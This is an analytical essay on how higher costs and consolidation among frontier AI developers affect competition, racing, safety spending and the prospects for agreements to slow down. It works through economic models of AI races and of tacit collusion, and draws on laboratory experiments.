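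The $5.6 million figure for DeepSeek's final training run leaves out research that probably cost more than the run itself. If final runs took the same share of research compute spending at DeepSeek as at MiniMax and Z.ai, the total would be $25 million to $45 million. *Olmo 3* (2025), a report on a fully open American model, reports how long training took instead of a single dollar figure. Its developers caution that even this time mostly covers applying a recipe they had already found.

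Grogan (2026) argues in *The End of the Foundation Model Era* that training large models no longer protects the leaders from competition. He compares a cost of under $6 million for DeepSeek's R1 with Amodei's forecast of $5 billion to $10 billion for a frontier run. But the $6 million was the cost of V3, the model DeepSeek built R1 from, and it covered only the official training. Z.ai's accounts are a better guide to what a follower pays. In early 2025 it was spending at a rate of over $600 million a year, which is much less than the leaders spend but still far more than most start-ups can afford.

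### Who pays for developers that lose money

Many AI developers have backers with reasons to fund them other than sales revenue. Selling access to a model may not cover even a follower's costs. Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, estimates that open models account for about a third of AI use but only 4% of the revenue. The Cournot model's prediction that higher costs leave room for fewer developers would apply fully if developers had to live on their own sales.

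Investors may accept years of losses if they expect to sell their shares for more than they paid. Cloud companies have a further reason to accept losses, which Grogan describes. When Amazon invests in Anthropic, Anthropic spends much of the money on Amazon's computing services, so some of it returns to Amazon as revenue. Amazon had invested $8 billion, and by February 2026 it valued its stake at $60.6 billion. A cloud company can tolerate higher computing prices more easily than an ordinary investor because it collects part of them. But the arrangement lasts only as long as the cloud company expects the developer to succeed, and it has mainly helped leading developers.

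Governments that want to avoid depending on foreign companies might support a domestic developer even if it never makes a profit. The OECD warns that countries relying on imported AI could face higher prices, service interruptions or another country's export controls. Grogan argues that an open-weight model removes some of that risk, because a government that holds the parameters can keep using the model whatever its developer does.

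DeepSeek grew out of an investment firm and seems to have had enough money from the start. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) quotes its chief executive as saying that the ban on advanced chips was the company's problem and that money never had been. For a developer like that, higher costs matter less than a rule that stops it from buying chips.

### Costs that stop at the border

A cost that only one country imposes can move the field abroad without shrinking it. Suppose that two of the four identical developers in the Cournot example, each with a marginal cost of 10 and a fixed cost of 4, are American, and that an American rule raises their marginal cost to 12. The price rises from 12 to 12.8. Before fixed costs, each American developer now earns 0.64, too little to stay, while each foreign developer earns 7.84, up from 4. Once both American developers have left, two more foreign developers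 can enter and break even, which brings the number of developers back to four, all of them abroad.

A country can impose some of the same costs on foreign developers. An audit requirement for every model sold in America would apply to a Chinese company selling there, but it would be harder to enforce against an open-weight model that anyone can download and run. Export controls raise costs only for foreign developers, and Chinese developers have stayed within months of the frontier despite them.

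### Many followers, few leaders

None of this shows that a newcomer can take the lead. Epoch AI found that every model at the frontier of its general index since 2023 had come from the United States. Dozens of developers could work a few months behind the frontier while only two or three moved it forward. In that case, higher costs might remove several leaders even as the total number of developers grew.

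Copying and distillation make it cheap to follow the leading developers, but they don't help a developer that has caught up, because it has nobody left to copy. To overtake the leaders, it must make discoveries faster than they do, and Epoch AI doubts that developers with less compute can. The leaders can run more experiments, and they pay junior researchers about twice as much as DeepSeek does. SemiAnalysis' *Are open models catching up* describes a repeating pattern in which a frontier laboratory makes an advance and other developers then work out how it did so. If the leaders slowed down, followers would keep gaining for some months and then have to pay for the costly exploration themselves.

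Close followers can still affect the pace by pressuring the leader. Suppose followers match each new model after four months and sell the result for much less. A leader that releases a better model every four months always has something that customers can't buy more cheaply. If it waits six months, it spends the last two competing with equally good, cheaper models. If Ball is right about how quickly a new model has to earn back its cost, those two months could be expensive.

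Events in 2026 partly support this view. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reported in July that businesses were moving routine work to open-weight models because the leading models were too expensive, and that some American companies were scrambling to respond. In May, Amodei had estimated that China was six to twelve months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. Ten weeks later, Moonshot released Kimi K3, which rivalled the best American models on key benchmarks. But *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) found it well below the newest frontier models on cyber tasks, so Amodei may have been right about those capabilities. The leaders also keep an advantage in long, complicated work. On a demanding test of AI agents reported in Carey's *Mozilla Report*, GPT-5.5 scored 83.4% and the best open model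 67.9%. Followers therefore compete most strongly on routine work, and a leader could respond by cutting prices without speeding up its research.

Close followers could slow the leaders down if copying were so quick and cheap that a leader would earn too little from a discovery to justify paying for it. There is no sign of this so far. Open-weight models were about three months behind the leaders in October 2025 and about four months behind in early 2026, yet the leaders kept multiplying their spending on compute over the same period.

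## The view that fewer developers race less

If higher costs drove some frontier developers out, the others might have less reason to hurry. A developer that reaches a capability first takes customers and profits from its rivals, but if its haste caused a catastrophe, everyone would suffer. With fewer rivals, it has less to gain from hurrying and is responsible for a larger share of the danger. Several researchers have modeled this argument, and most find that developers take fewer risks when there are fewer of them, though it is less clear that they also take longer to develop AI.

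### Skill and risk-taking

Many later models build on the one in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016). In that model, n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c, a random number between 0 and µ, and chooses a level of safety s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.

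If the winning team succeeds, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is the "enmity" between teams. A disaster leaves every team with 0, so when e = 1, a team minds losing as much as it minds a disaster. The number µ measures how much skill matters compared with risk-taking. When µ is small, a less skilled team can overtake a more skilled one by skipping a few precautions.

Suppose that no team knows how capable anyone is, including itself. If a team cuts its safety by a small amount ε, its chance of winning rises by ε/µ, and winning instead of losing is worth se to it. In return it accepts an extra chance ε of disaster, but only if it wins, which happens one time in n. It stops cutting when the gain, seε/µ, equals the cost, ε/n. This gives

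s = µ/(en),

up to a maximum of 1. A team in a larger field is less likely to win, so its own carelessness is less likely to matter, but carelessness improves its chances by just as much as before.

The effect of the number of teams also depends on what they know about each other. The table shows the chance of disaster, calculated from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas with an enmity of 0.5.

| What teams know | Skill matters little (µ = 1): two teams | Five teams | Skill matters a lot (µ = 6): two teams | Five teams |
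|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 0% | 60% | 0% | 0% |
| Only their own capability | 56% | 72% | 2.1% | 0.5% |
| Everyone's capability | 42% | 67% | 8% | 19% |

Two teams are at least as safe as five in every case but one. Five are safer when each team knows only its own capability and skill matters enough, because the weak teams take the risks and a weak team rarely wins in a large field.

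Frontier AI is probably closest to the case in which everyone's capability is known, because developers release their models and outsiders test them. In that case, a leader that is ahead of the second team by Δ chooses a safety level of Δ/e, or complete safety if Δ is larger than e. It cuts safety only enough to make overtaking it not worth the risk. The average lead is µ/(n + 1), so it shrinks as the number of teams grows.

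This result supports consolidation through higher costs less than it seems to. The formulas compare fields with a random mix of strong and weak teams, whereas higher costs might remove only the weak ones. Suppose five teams have capabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. The leader is ahead by 0.1, so with an enmity of 0.5 it chooses a safety level of 20%. If higher costs remove the bottom three teams, the leader still chooses 20%. If they remove only the second team instead, the leader is ahead by 0.4 and chooses 80%. So if higher costs remove only small developers, as many critics of regulation expect, the leaders would race as hard as before.

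Armstrong and colleagues suggested encouraging teams to merge, which would help most if the top two did so. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) studies a way to reduce the danger without reducing the number of teams. Every team promises to donate part of its profits to good causes if it wins, which makes losing less bad compared with winning. Suppose three teams know each other's capabilities, and µ and e both equal 1. The chance of disaster is 75%, and removing one team lowers it to 67%. If all three teams instead pledge half the profits to causes they regard as 40% as bad as a disaster, it falls to 61%.

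These models don't include time, so they are more about safety than pace. If a higher score means an earlier finish, a smaller field finishes later for two reasons. Its winner takes more precautions, and the best of a few random teams is usually weaker than the best of many. The second reason again doesn't apply if only weak teams leave.

### The same resources in fewer hands

*The AGI Race and Existential Risk* (Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn, 2026) addresses pace directly. It models firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning systems that match or exceed people at a wide range of mental tasks. Each firm divides limited resources between speed and safety. Prioritizing speed raises its chance of being first, while prioritizing safety makes a catastrophe less likely but delays AGI.

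They compare industries with the same total resources but different numbers of firms. With more firms, a larger share of the total goes to speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more likely to cause a catastrophe. The comparison applies to a merger, or to a cost increase that drives out a firm whose chips and staff go to the remaining firms. Consolidation would then slow development even though the industry had lost no computing capacity, because the remaining firms would move some of that capacity to safety.

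In the model, each firm also expects to benefit from achieving AGI only if the number of firms is below a critical level. Above that level, firms still race, even though they expect achieving AGI to leave them worse off. In an article from UChicago Harris (2026), the public policy school where two of the three economists work, Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hurt a firm whether or not it joined the race, so it may as well try to win.

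Competition can lead firms to race to build AGI even when all of them would be better off if nobody built it. Suppose that building AGI safely is worth 100 to the winner, a catastrophe is worth −400 to every firm, and AGI has a 30% chance of causing one whoever builds it. Building AGI is then worth 0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 400 = −50 to a firm, so a firm with no rivals would not do it. But if a rival is going to build it anyway, staying out is worth −0.3 × 400 = −120. Each firm then prefers to race, because racing gives it a chance of winning and the risk of catastrophe is the same either way.

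Liability is one of the few cost increases that could change this calculation without driving any developer out. Tan (2025) argues in *The Suicide Region* that a race of this kind stops only if developers are liable for the ruin they cause, and derives how much liability would make waiting worthwhile again. However, a developer can't pay more than it owns, so a court could hardly make it pay for all the damage from a very large catastrophe.

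### How much delay a developer will accept

In *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, estimates how many months longer development would take with fewer developers. The model covers a takeoff period that starts when AI can automate machine learning engineering and ends when it surpasses human scientists in every field. Each developer uses a fixed 5% of its compute for safety research, chooses what share to use for making its models more capable, and serves customers with the rest.

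Capable models create a hazard, the chance per month of a catastrophe caused by AI, given that none has happened yet. Going slower gives safety research more time before each new level of capability, but it also adds months of exposure to dangerous models. With Gan's numbers, the benefit outweighs the added exposure. Let V, the value of a month, be the amount by which the total hazard over the takeoff period falls if every developer takes one month longer.

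Now suppose there are N identical developers, and one considers arriving a month later than the others. Its models account for 1/N of the hazard, so the delay reduces the total by only V/N. The developer weighs this reduction against two losses.

One is the cost of waiting. The developer's future earnings all arrive a month later, which reduces their value by the monthly discount rate, r.

The other is a smaller chance of winning the prize, Π. In this contest, each month of head start multiplies a developer's odds against a rival by e^κ (here e is the mathematical constant, about 2.718), so κ measures how much it pays to be early. When all N are level, a month's delay reduces a developer's chance of winning by about κ(N − 1)/N². It also owns a business worth B whether it wins or loses, so before the delay it can expect Π/N + B in total. The expected loss, as a fraction of that total, is

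κ(N − 1)Π / [N(Π + NB)].

The developer accepts the delay if V/N is at least as large as the two losses together. Multiplying everything by N gives Gan's condition:

V ≥ Nr + κ(N − 1)Π/(Π + NB).

Gan sets r at 0.25% a month, κ at 7.5% a month and Π at three times B. With three developers, the right-hand side is 3 × 0.25% + 7.5% × 2 × 3/6, or about 8.3% a month. A developer will therefore slow down by a month only if a month's delay by everyone would cut the total hazard by at least 0.083.

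| Number of developers | Nr | Contest for the prize | Hurdle, % a month | Compute spent on capability research | Takeoff period | Probability of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.5 | 4.5 | 5.0 | 11% | 27.7 months | 53% |
| Three | 0.75 | 7.5 | 8.3 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| Four | 1.0 | 9.6 | 10.6 | 95% | 14.6 months | 81% |
| Any number, under a common rule | n/a | n/a | 0.25 | 0.06% | 69 months | 6% |

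The last row shows what the developers would choose if one rule set the same research share for all of them. Since nobody could get ahead, speed would no longer help anyone win the prize, and the choice would reflect the whole hazard. A single developer would face the same threshold, because the condition becomes V ≥ r when N = 1.

Going from three developers to two adds nearly ten months to the takeoff period. By comparison, a 20% rise in the price of computing delays a developer by about seven weeks if its computing grows fourfold a year. If these numbers are roughly right, losing a close rival would slow development far more than the higher costs that drove that rival out.

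But the effect depends heavily on how many developers there are already. Developers spend 95% on research whether there are four or five of them, because they can't spend more without cutting safety. So if one of the five American frontier developers left, the takeoff period would not lengthen. A second exit would add 3.4 months. The large delay comes only when the field shrinks from three developers to two.

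Chinese developers complicate the count further. Gan models only domestic competition, but with κ at 7.5% a month, a developer seven months behind, the average Chinese lag on Epoch AI's general index, would still have about 59% of the leader's odds of winning. That seems high, given that no Chinese model has led the index since 2023. If it is right, however, higher American costs that pushed out two American developers would still leave the others with plenty of rivals.

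### How much of this is assumption

Gan presents the numbers as a scenario, not as estimates. The 18-month takeoff and the 75% chance of catastrophe come from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. The same example assumes that a safety regime could lower that chance to 40%, and Gan uses this assumption to work out how quickly safety research reduces the hazard. The 50% research share, the size of the prize and the six-month doubling time for compute are also assumptions.

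Nobody has measured κ. Gan chose the value that makes three developers spend exactly 50% of their compute on research, so the result for three developers is an input, and only the results for other numbers of developers are predictions. If κ were half as large, three developers would take 29.4 months, longer than two take in the table. If it were twice as large, they would take 14.6 months, the same as four. Halving or doubling κ therefore changes the time about as much as removing or adding a developer.

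The results also depend on the assumed chance of catastrophe. Gan repeats the calculation with a 25% chance at full speed and again finds that three developers race much faster than they would under a common rule, but competition for the prize explains less of the difference. When the chance is below about 12%, the model can't reproduce the assumed research share, because the losses from waiting would by themselves lead three developers to devote more than 50% to research. Median estimates in surveys of AI researchers are 5% to 10%, though Gan argues that the chance during a full-speed takeoff should be higher than these general estimates.

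Some of the results are hard to believe for real companies. In the four-developer case, each developer spends 95% of its compute on research and 5% on safety, which leaves none for customers. The model allows this because it leaves out customer revenue during takeoff. If Anthropic stopped serving customers, it would lose the income that pays for its research. Real developers would therefore have to keep research well below 95% of their compute, and the differences between two, three and four developers would probably be smaller.

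The developers in the model also choose one research share and keep it throughout, whereas those in Fudenberg and Koh's two-firm model can speed up or pause at any time. When a developer leaves, the others don't get its compute. If they bought its chips, they would finish sooner than the table indicates.

The direction of the result is more reliable than the number of months. In the condition above, a smaller N reduces both the loss from waiting and the competition for the prize, whatever the values of r and κ. But the direction depends on dividing the hazard by N, which is open to dispute.

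### Slowing down without losing a developer

The number of rivals matters less than what each can gain by getting ahead of them. If the prize went to a random developer, three developers would spend only 0.33% of their compute on capability research, and the takeoff period would last 55 months. If they competed for the prize but each counted all the hazard from its own research, they would spend 3.1%. They spend 50% only when they compete and each counts just a third of that hazard, which makes it three times as willing to run risks for the prize.

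In the ideal form of open source, every developer immediately publishes everything it learns about capabilities, so nobody can get ahead. Each developer's discoveries also make every other developer's models more capable, so it bears the full hazard of its own research. Gan finds that developers would then slow to the 69-month pace of the common rule, however many there were.

Actual open-weight releases fall far short of this ideal because they usually reveal only part of what the developer has learned and often come months after the leaders' models. With κ at 7.5% a month, a four-month head start still improves a developer's odds against each rival by about 35%. Some developers would also keep part of their research private, and foreign rivals could use whatever the others published. Even so, the result is another reason to think very quick copying would make leaders less eager to race.

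If only one of the three developers slows to the common rule's pace, the other two reduce their research only from 50% to 35%. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about 27% of the reduction that a common rule would bring. Gan concludes that voluntary pledges would not hold, and that the White House Accord of September 2026 would not slow the race because it lets each developer choose its own speed.

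With fewer developers, though, one developer's restraint could be more likely to lead others to slow down. Gan finds that when one of N developers slows slightly, its rivals also slow if the ratio of the prize to B, Π/B, is greater than N(N − 2), and speed up if it is smaller. With two developers the threshold is zero, so the other always slows. With four it is eight, so if the prize is worth three times B, the other three would use any spare compute to go faster. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues are more optimistic about commitments, because in their model competitors should slow down when one firm convincingly commits to moving more cautiously.

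### What higher costs do to the remaining developers

A developer that survives a cost increase has fewer rivals, but it also has less money for everything else, including safety. In the model of Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, giving each firm fewer resources always delays AGI, but the effect on the chance that AGI causes a catastrophe depends on the number of firms. A catastrophe becomes less likely when there are more firms than the critical number. With fewer firms than that, it becomes more likely, because firms that could do safety work have fewer resources for it.

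A cost increase could therefore reduce the danger by removing firms but also increase it by making the remaining firms poorer. According to UChicago Harris, Dziuda recommends combining limits on the number of competitors with financial support for those that remain. Higher electricity prices or copyright royalties would instead leave the remaining firms with less money.

Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, ask when more expensive computing makes developers safer. Each developer in their model buys computing and divides it between performance and safety. Its performance p grows with the computing it spends on performance, X_p, and its safety s grows with the computing it spends on safety, X_s:

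p = constant × X_p^β

s = constant × X_s^α × p^(−θ)

Here s is the odds that the developer avoids a disaster, so s = 4 means an 80% chance. The exponent β measures how quickly performance improves with more computing, and α does the same for safety. The exponent θ measures how much harder safety becomes as performance improves. If θ = 1.5, a 1% rise in performance lowers the odds of avoiding a disaster by about 1.5%.

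When identical developers all pay the same price, more expensive computing makes a disaster less likely only if

θ > α/β.

To see why, suppose a developer halves its computing and keeps dividing it in the same proportions. Less safety research reduces s by a factor of 2^α, while weaker performance raises it by a factor of 2^(θβ), so s rises overall when θβ exceeds α. If α and β are both 0.5 and the developer starts with an 80% chance of avoiding disaster, halving its computing raises that chance to about 83% when θ is 1.5 and lowers it to about 77% when θ is 0.5.

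Nobody knows the value of θ for frontier AI, and it may change as models become more capable. Jensen and colleagues found far less research on how computing improves safety than on how it improves performance. They also tested their claims by solving the model for many combinations of values, which is weaker than a proof. The model's main limitation for the question of consolidation is that no developer can enter or leave the race. Their condition therefore shows how the remaining developers would respond to a higher price, but not whether that price would reduce the number of developers.

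Their model does allow one developer to pay less than its rival, which is similar to a rule that raises costs mainly for small developers. If the advantage is large enough, the rival is practically unable to compete, and the favoured developer can win while being very safe. A smaller advantage can make a disaster more likely, because the favoured developer buys more computing while its rival is still close enough to worry about. A cost increase that weakens small developers without removing them could therefore be worse for safety than either no increase or a very large one. The result for a large advantage assumes that developers care only about winning. A leader that earned more from every improvement would have a reason to keep moving fast even without a competitor.

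Unlike other costs, spending on mandatory safety work directly reduces the danger, but it could also speed up the race. Gan finds that if every developer had to spend 25% of its compute on safety instead of 5%, three developers would raise their research share from 50% to 75%. The probability of catastrophe would fall from 75% to about 54%, but by the model's formula for arrival dates, the takeoff period would shrink from 18 months to about 16. Once AI models are safer, another month of delay prevents less harm, so developers are less willing to wait.

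Costs that reduce the prize have the opposite effect. In Gan's calculations, lowering the prize from half of the industry's total value to a quarter cuts the research share of three developers from 50% to 8% and the probability of catastrophe to 49%, slightly lower than with two developers competing for the original prize. A tax on the leader's profits might therefore slow the race more than driving out a competitor would.

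Consolidation could make the prize larger, since the winner would share the market with fewer others. If the third developer's exit doubled the prize, the hurdle for the remaining two would be 6.1% a month instead of 5.0%. They would still race less than three developers did, but the difference would be about a third smaller than with an unchanged prize.

### When fewer developers would not be slower

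Gan's main result depends on how the hazard changes when a developer leaves. The calculation assumes that, at any given research share, the industry's total hazard doesn't depend on the number of developers. When three become two, each remaining developer's part of the total therefore rises from a third to a half, which gives that developer a stronger reason to be careful. Gan makes this assumption to isolate the effect of competition, and also considers a case in which each developer's models carry the same hazard however many others there are. The hurdles below follow from the two formulas, with the same values of r, κ and Π as before.

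| Number of developers | Hurdle if they divide a fixed total hazard | Hurdle if each adds its own hazard |
|---|---|---|
| Two | 5.0% a month | 7.5% a month |
| Three | 8.3% | 8.3% |
| Four | 10.6% | 8.0% |
| Five | 12.5% | 7.5% |

If each developer adds its own hazard, developers race exactly as hard in a field of two as in a field of five, and hardest in a field of three. Consolidation from five to three would therefore make each remaining developer slightly faster. As the field grows, each developer has more rivals to beat, but its chance of the prize becomes a smaller part of what it owns. Beyond three developers, the second effect outweighs the first.

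The second assumption seems closer to what would happen if a frontier developer closed. If SpaceXAI stopped making models, OpenAI's would not become more dangerous. Fewer developers would still be safer, because a catastrophe could start in fewer places, and Gan finds that the total risk rises with each added developer from one to five. But the claim that fewer developers would be slower loses most of its support, unless only one remains.

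Competition can even make firms too slow in some circumstances. *AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) models two firms that each decide whether to release a possibly unsafe AI system now or later. A firm that waits can run its own imperfect tests and see what happens if its rival releases first, but the first to release wins a larger share of the market.

Choi and colleagues compare the firms' choices with those that would maximize their combined earnings, as if they had merged. If being first is valuable enough, both firms may release early even though they would earn more by waiting. This race to the bottom is more likely when the two systems are similar, because they are then more likely to both be safe, and a firm gains more by beating a rival whose system is safe to the market.

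The opposite can happen when the firms' own tests are poor and their systems are very similar. Each firm can then learn whether its own system is safe by watching the other's release. Each would like its rival to take the risk of releasing first, so one or both wait, even when they would earn more together by releasing immediately. A merger would speed up release, because the merged company would have no rival to wait for.

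Frontier AI looks more like the race to the bottom. If Dean Ball is right that a new model has only a short time to earn back its cost, waiting to learn from a rival is expensive. The case for waiting also depends on a firm being able to withdraw an unsafe system before it does further harm. A firm may be able to withdraw a chatbot that gives bad medical advice, but not a system that has escaped its control.

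Choi and colleagues also find cases in which the same two firms could either wait or race. When they race, each releases early because it fears missing out, though it would wait if it expected the other to wait. Reducing the field to two developers would not be enough to prevent such a race, since each would still need a reason to believe that the other would wait.

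## The view that fewer developers can agree to slow down

A developer that slows down alone loses ground to its rivals and, in Gan's three-developer example, reduces the danger only about a quarter as much as a common rule would. Having fewer developers might help them agree to slow down together, even if it doesn't make each one more cautious individually. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) makes this argument about countries, noting that rivals cooperate more easily when they are few and share a large stake, and that a pause between the two leading AI powers would meet both conditions.

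Economists have studied the same problem in tacit collusion, where companies keep prices high without a contract. No court would enforce such an arrangement, so it lasts only as long as each company expects to lose more than it would gain by breaking it.

### How group size affects the temptation to cheat

*The Economics of Tacit Collusion* (Ivaldi, Jullien and colleagues, 2003), written for the European Commission, sets out the standard model. Suppose N equal companies sell the same product and together earn a profit of π in each period while they all keep the price high, so each receives π/N. A company that cheats by charging slightly less takes the whole market and earns π for one period. The others then cut their prices too, and no company makes a profit again.

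Let δ be the value a company places today on a dollar it will earn next period. If it cooperates forever, its profits are worth

π/N × (1 + δ + δ² + …) = π/[N(1 − δ)].

Cheating is worth π. Cooperation is at least as good if 1/[N(1 − δ)] is 1 or more, which means

δ ≥ 1 − 1/N.

A company in a larger group has more customers to take from its rivals and a smaller share of future profits to lose.

| Equal companies | Lowest δ at which they cooperate | Highest interest rate per period | Highest chance per period that one company wins for good |
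|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.50 | 100% | 50% |
| 3 | 0.67 | 50% | 33% |
| 6 | 0.83 | 20% | 17% |
| 10 | 0.90 | 11% | 10% |

A period is the time the others take to notice cheating and respond. If AI developers could notice and respond to cheating within a year, even ten of them would cooperate at any interest rate below 11% a year. The number of developers would therefore hardly matter if interest rates were ordinary and detection was quick.

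It matters much more if one developer might soon win for good, because the others could no longer punish it. Ivaldi and colleagues model this as a drastic innovation that drives the innovator's rival out of the market. If the chance of one in each period is ρ, two companies cooperate only if δ is at least 1/[2(1 − ρ)]. Extending the calculation to N companies gives

δ(1 − ρ) ≥ 1 − 1/N.

Even companies that value next year's profits as highly as this year's (δ = 1) will cooperate only if ρ is no more than 1/N, the limit in the table's last column. If AI developers take a year to respond to cheating, and the chance of a decisive breakthrough is 20% a year, two or three developers could keep an agreement, but six could not.

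That calculation is too optimistic in assuming that cheating doesn't change who makes the breakthrough. A developer that secretly kept working while the others slowed down would improve its own chance of making it, which is the main reason to cheat. But the model is also too pessimistic, because a developer that races might cause a catastrophe that ruins it too, a risk that a company doesn't take when it cuts its prices.

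### Unequal developers and newcomers

When companies share the gains unequally, the one with the smallest share, s, has the most to gain by cheating, and it cooperates only if δ is at least 1 − s. Suppose the five American frontier developers shared the gains from an agreement in proportion to their compute at the end of 2025. SpaceXAI, with a tenth of the total, would need a δ of 0.90, the same as if ten developers shared the gains equally. If SpaceXAI left the field, Meta would have the smallest share, 18%, and the required δ would fall to 0.82. Higher costs that removed the smallest developer could therefore make an agreement easier to keep, even though removing weak teams did not make the leader more careful in the example based on Armstrong and colleagues' model.

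But a developer with a tenth of the compute might not be able to take the whole prize by cheating. Ivaldi and colleagues find that when capacity is limited, the largest company is the most tempted to cheat, because it can gain the most sales and has the least to lose from retaliation. With two companies, the required δ equals the larger one's share of their combined capacity, as long as the smaller one can't serve the whole market. If one has three times the other's capacity, the required δ is 0.75, the same as for four equal companies in the basic model. Consolidation that left one dominant developer and one weak one might therefore not make an agreement to slow down much easier to sustain.

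Leading developers also want different terms from those who are behind. If everyone cut their computing by the same percentage, the leader would keep its lead. Followers would prefer a cap on capability, which would let them catch up. Companies that fix prices disagree in a similar way, since those with lower costs prefer a lower price.

Higher costs could also protect an agreement by keeping newcomers out. Ivaldi and colleagues consider two companies that face a chance µ in each future period that a newcomer will enter and wipe out that period's profits. They cooperate only if δ is at least 1/(2 − µ). When µ is 50%, that is 0.67, so the threat of entry makes cooperation as hard as adding a third company would. American developers would face a similar threat from Chinese developers a few months behind them, and higher costs in America wouldn't remove it.

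### Two firms facing the same danger

Fudenberg and Koh ask when two firms that care only about profit would slow down without government intervention. Each firm can develop at any speed from 0 (a pause) to 1 (the fastest possible). A safety threshold, which represents the progress of safety research and institutions, rises at a fixed speed g between 0 and 1. There is no danger while both firms are at or below the threshold. Once either is above it, both face the risk of a disaster that would permanently end their profits, and this risk can increase with the distance above the threshold.

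A firm's profit grows at rate α when its own capability advances at full speed and shrinks at rate β when its rival's does, with α greater than β. If both firms race, each firm's profit grows at α − β. If both keep pace with the safety threshold, they avoid the danger, but each firm's profit grows at only g(α − β). Pacing therefore lowers each firm's profit growth by (1 − g)(α − β).

The result depends on how this cost compares with λ, the constant hazard that would reduce the value of racing by as much as the changing hazard does. The last column gives an example with α = 2, β = 1 and g = 0.5.

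| Hazard from racing | What the firms can do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| λ below (1 − g)(α − β) | Race; they can't sustain pacing | λ below 0.5 |
| λ between the two limits | Race or pace, depending on what each expects of the other | λ from 0.5 to 1 |
| λ above (1 − g)α | Pace; racing whatever happens is no longer in both firms' interest | λ above 1 |

Two firms may therefore race even with no other competitors. When the hazard is low, both firms earn more on average if both race than if both pace, after allowing for the chance of disaster, so they have no reason to agree to pace even if they trust each other.

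Firms would pace only if the risk of disaster were surprisingly high. If racing doubled both firms' profits every year and pacing at half speed raised them by 41%, the firms would pace only if racing carried at least a 29% chance of disaster each year. The median estimates of this risk in surveys of AI researchers are much lower, even though they aren't limited to a single year. However, the firms in the model count only their own lost profits. Fudenberg and Koh point out that firms that also cared about harm to society would find it easier to pace.

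Between the two limits, each firm's choice depends on what it expects the other to do. Fudenberg and Koh give an example with λ = 0.9 in which the leader is at the safety threshold and the follower is slightly behind. If the leader slows down, the follower catches up. The values below are relative to the leader's current rate of profit, and the first value follows from the model's formulas.

| What happens | Value to the leader |
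|---|---|
| The leader slows, the follower catches up, and both then pace | 0.370 |
| Both race from the start | 0.345 |
| The leader slows, the follower catches up, and both then race | 0.340 |

The leader gains from slowing down only if the follower will also go slowly once it catches up. The firms can sustain this arrangement by threatening to race forever if either breaks it. The threat is credible because, at this level of hazard, a firm's best response to a rival that races is to race too. Threats must be credible in price agreements as well, since a company won't punish cheating if doing so would hurt it more than ignoring the cheating.

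In this model, having only two firms makes pacing possible but doesn't guarantee it. The model doesn't include a third firm, so it can't show how much harder pacing would be in a larger field. It does suggest that higher costs could help even if neither firm left the field. A cost that made each advance in capability less profitable would reduce α and lower both limits, so the firms would pace at a lower hazard.

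### Hidden progress

Developers often can't see what their rivals are building until it is released. Fudenberg and Koh add a lag, L, between developing a capability and deploying it, and assume that a rival learns of the capability only at deployment. A firm that secretly races can then build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival notices, and it keeps that lead if the rival responds by racing.

The lag matters only when the hazard is between the two limits. Below the lower limit the firms wouldn't pace anyway, and above the upper limit they can pace despite any lag. Between the limits, they can pace only if the lag is short enough. The longest lag that allows pacing is about one month when λ is 0.6, four months when it is 0.8 and seven months when it is 0.9. These figures assume the same α, β and g, a constant hazard, a discount rate of 3 as in the example above, and a time unit of one year.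 They are only illustrative, but they show that a lag of a few months can prevent an agreement that both firms want.

Outside evaluators could shorten the lag. Fudenberg and Koh suggest embedding an organisation such as METR, which evaluates AI models, with the developers to track their internal research. But according to *Agreements Have a Clock*, two countries can sustain a pause only while the monitoring needed to deter secret advances costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. In its scenario, halving the cost of monitoring would keep cooperation possible through month 31.8, while doubling it would rule out cooperation from the start.

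Fewer developers would be less work to monitor. If every developer had to inspect every other, two developers would need two inspections and five would need twenty. With a shared evaluator, five developers would need only five inspections, so having fewer developers would save much less work.

Developers might start racing again by mistake even if they all kept their agreement to slow down. In a model that Ivaldi and colleagues describe, a company that loses its sales can't tell whether a rival undercut it or demand collapsed, so the companies have to start a price war in either case to deter cheating. Similarly, a rival's AI model could suddenly improve because the rival broke its promise or because it made a lucky discovery, and developers that never punished sudden improvements would invite cheating.

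### What happens in experiments

In laboratory experiments, researchers can change the number of competitors while keeping most other conditions the same. Huck, Normann and Oechssler (2004), in *Two are few and four are many*, had people play companies choosing how much to produce. Groups of two to five stayed together for 25 rounds. By producing less, a group could raise the price and its total profit, but each member could earn more by producing extra while the others held back.

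Horstmann (2016), in *Tacit Collusion in Oligopolies and Regulated Industries*, compared those results with others on a scale where 0 is the price that theory predicts if each company maximizes its own profit in a single round, and 1 is the price a monopolist would choose. He also reported new experiments in which 296 students played companies in groups of two, three or four, setting either prices or output for 60 rounds. They couldn't talk, but they saw every competitor's choices and profits. They earned an average of about €18. In some groups, one company had a better product, which gave it a predicted profit 50% higher than each rival's.

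| Companies in the group | 2004 experiment, choosing output | 2016 experiments, choosing output | 2016 experiments, choosing prices | 2016 experiments, choosing prices, one stronger company |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.83 | n/a |
| Three | 0.03 | 0.40 | 0.61 | 0.33 |
| Four | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.43 | 0.24 |
| Five | −0.11 | n/a | n/a | n/a |

Pairs cooperated most in every comparison. In the 2004 experiment, cooperation almost vanished with three companies, but Horstmann's groups of three and four still kept prices well above the competitive level. One stronger company reduced cooperation about as much as adding a third company to a pair.

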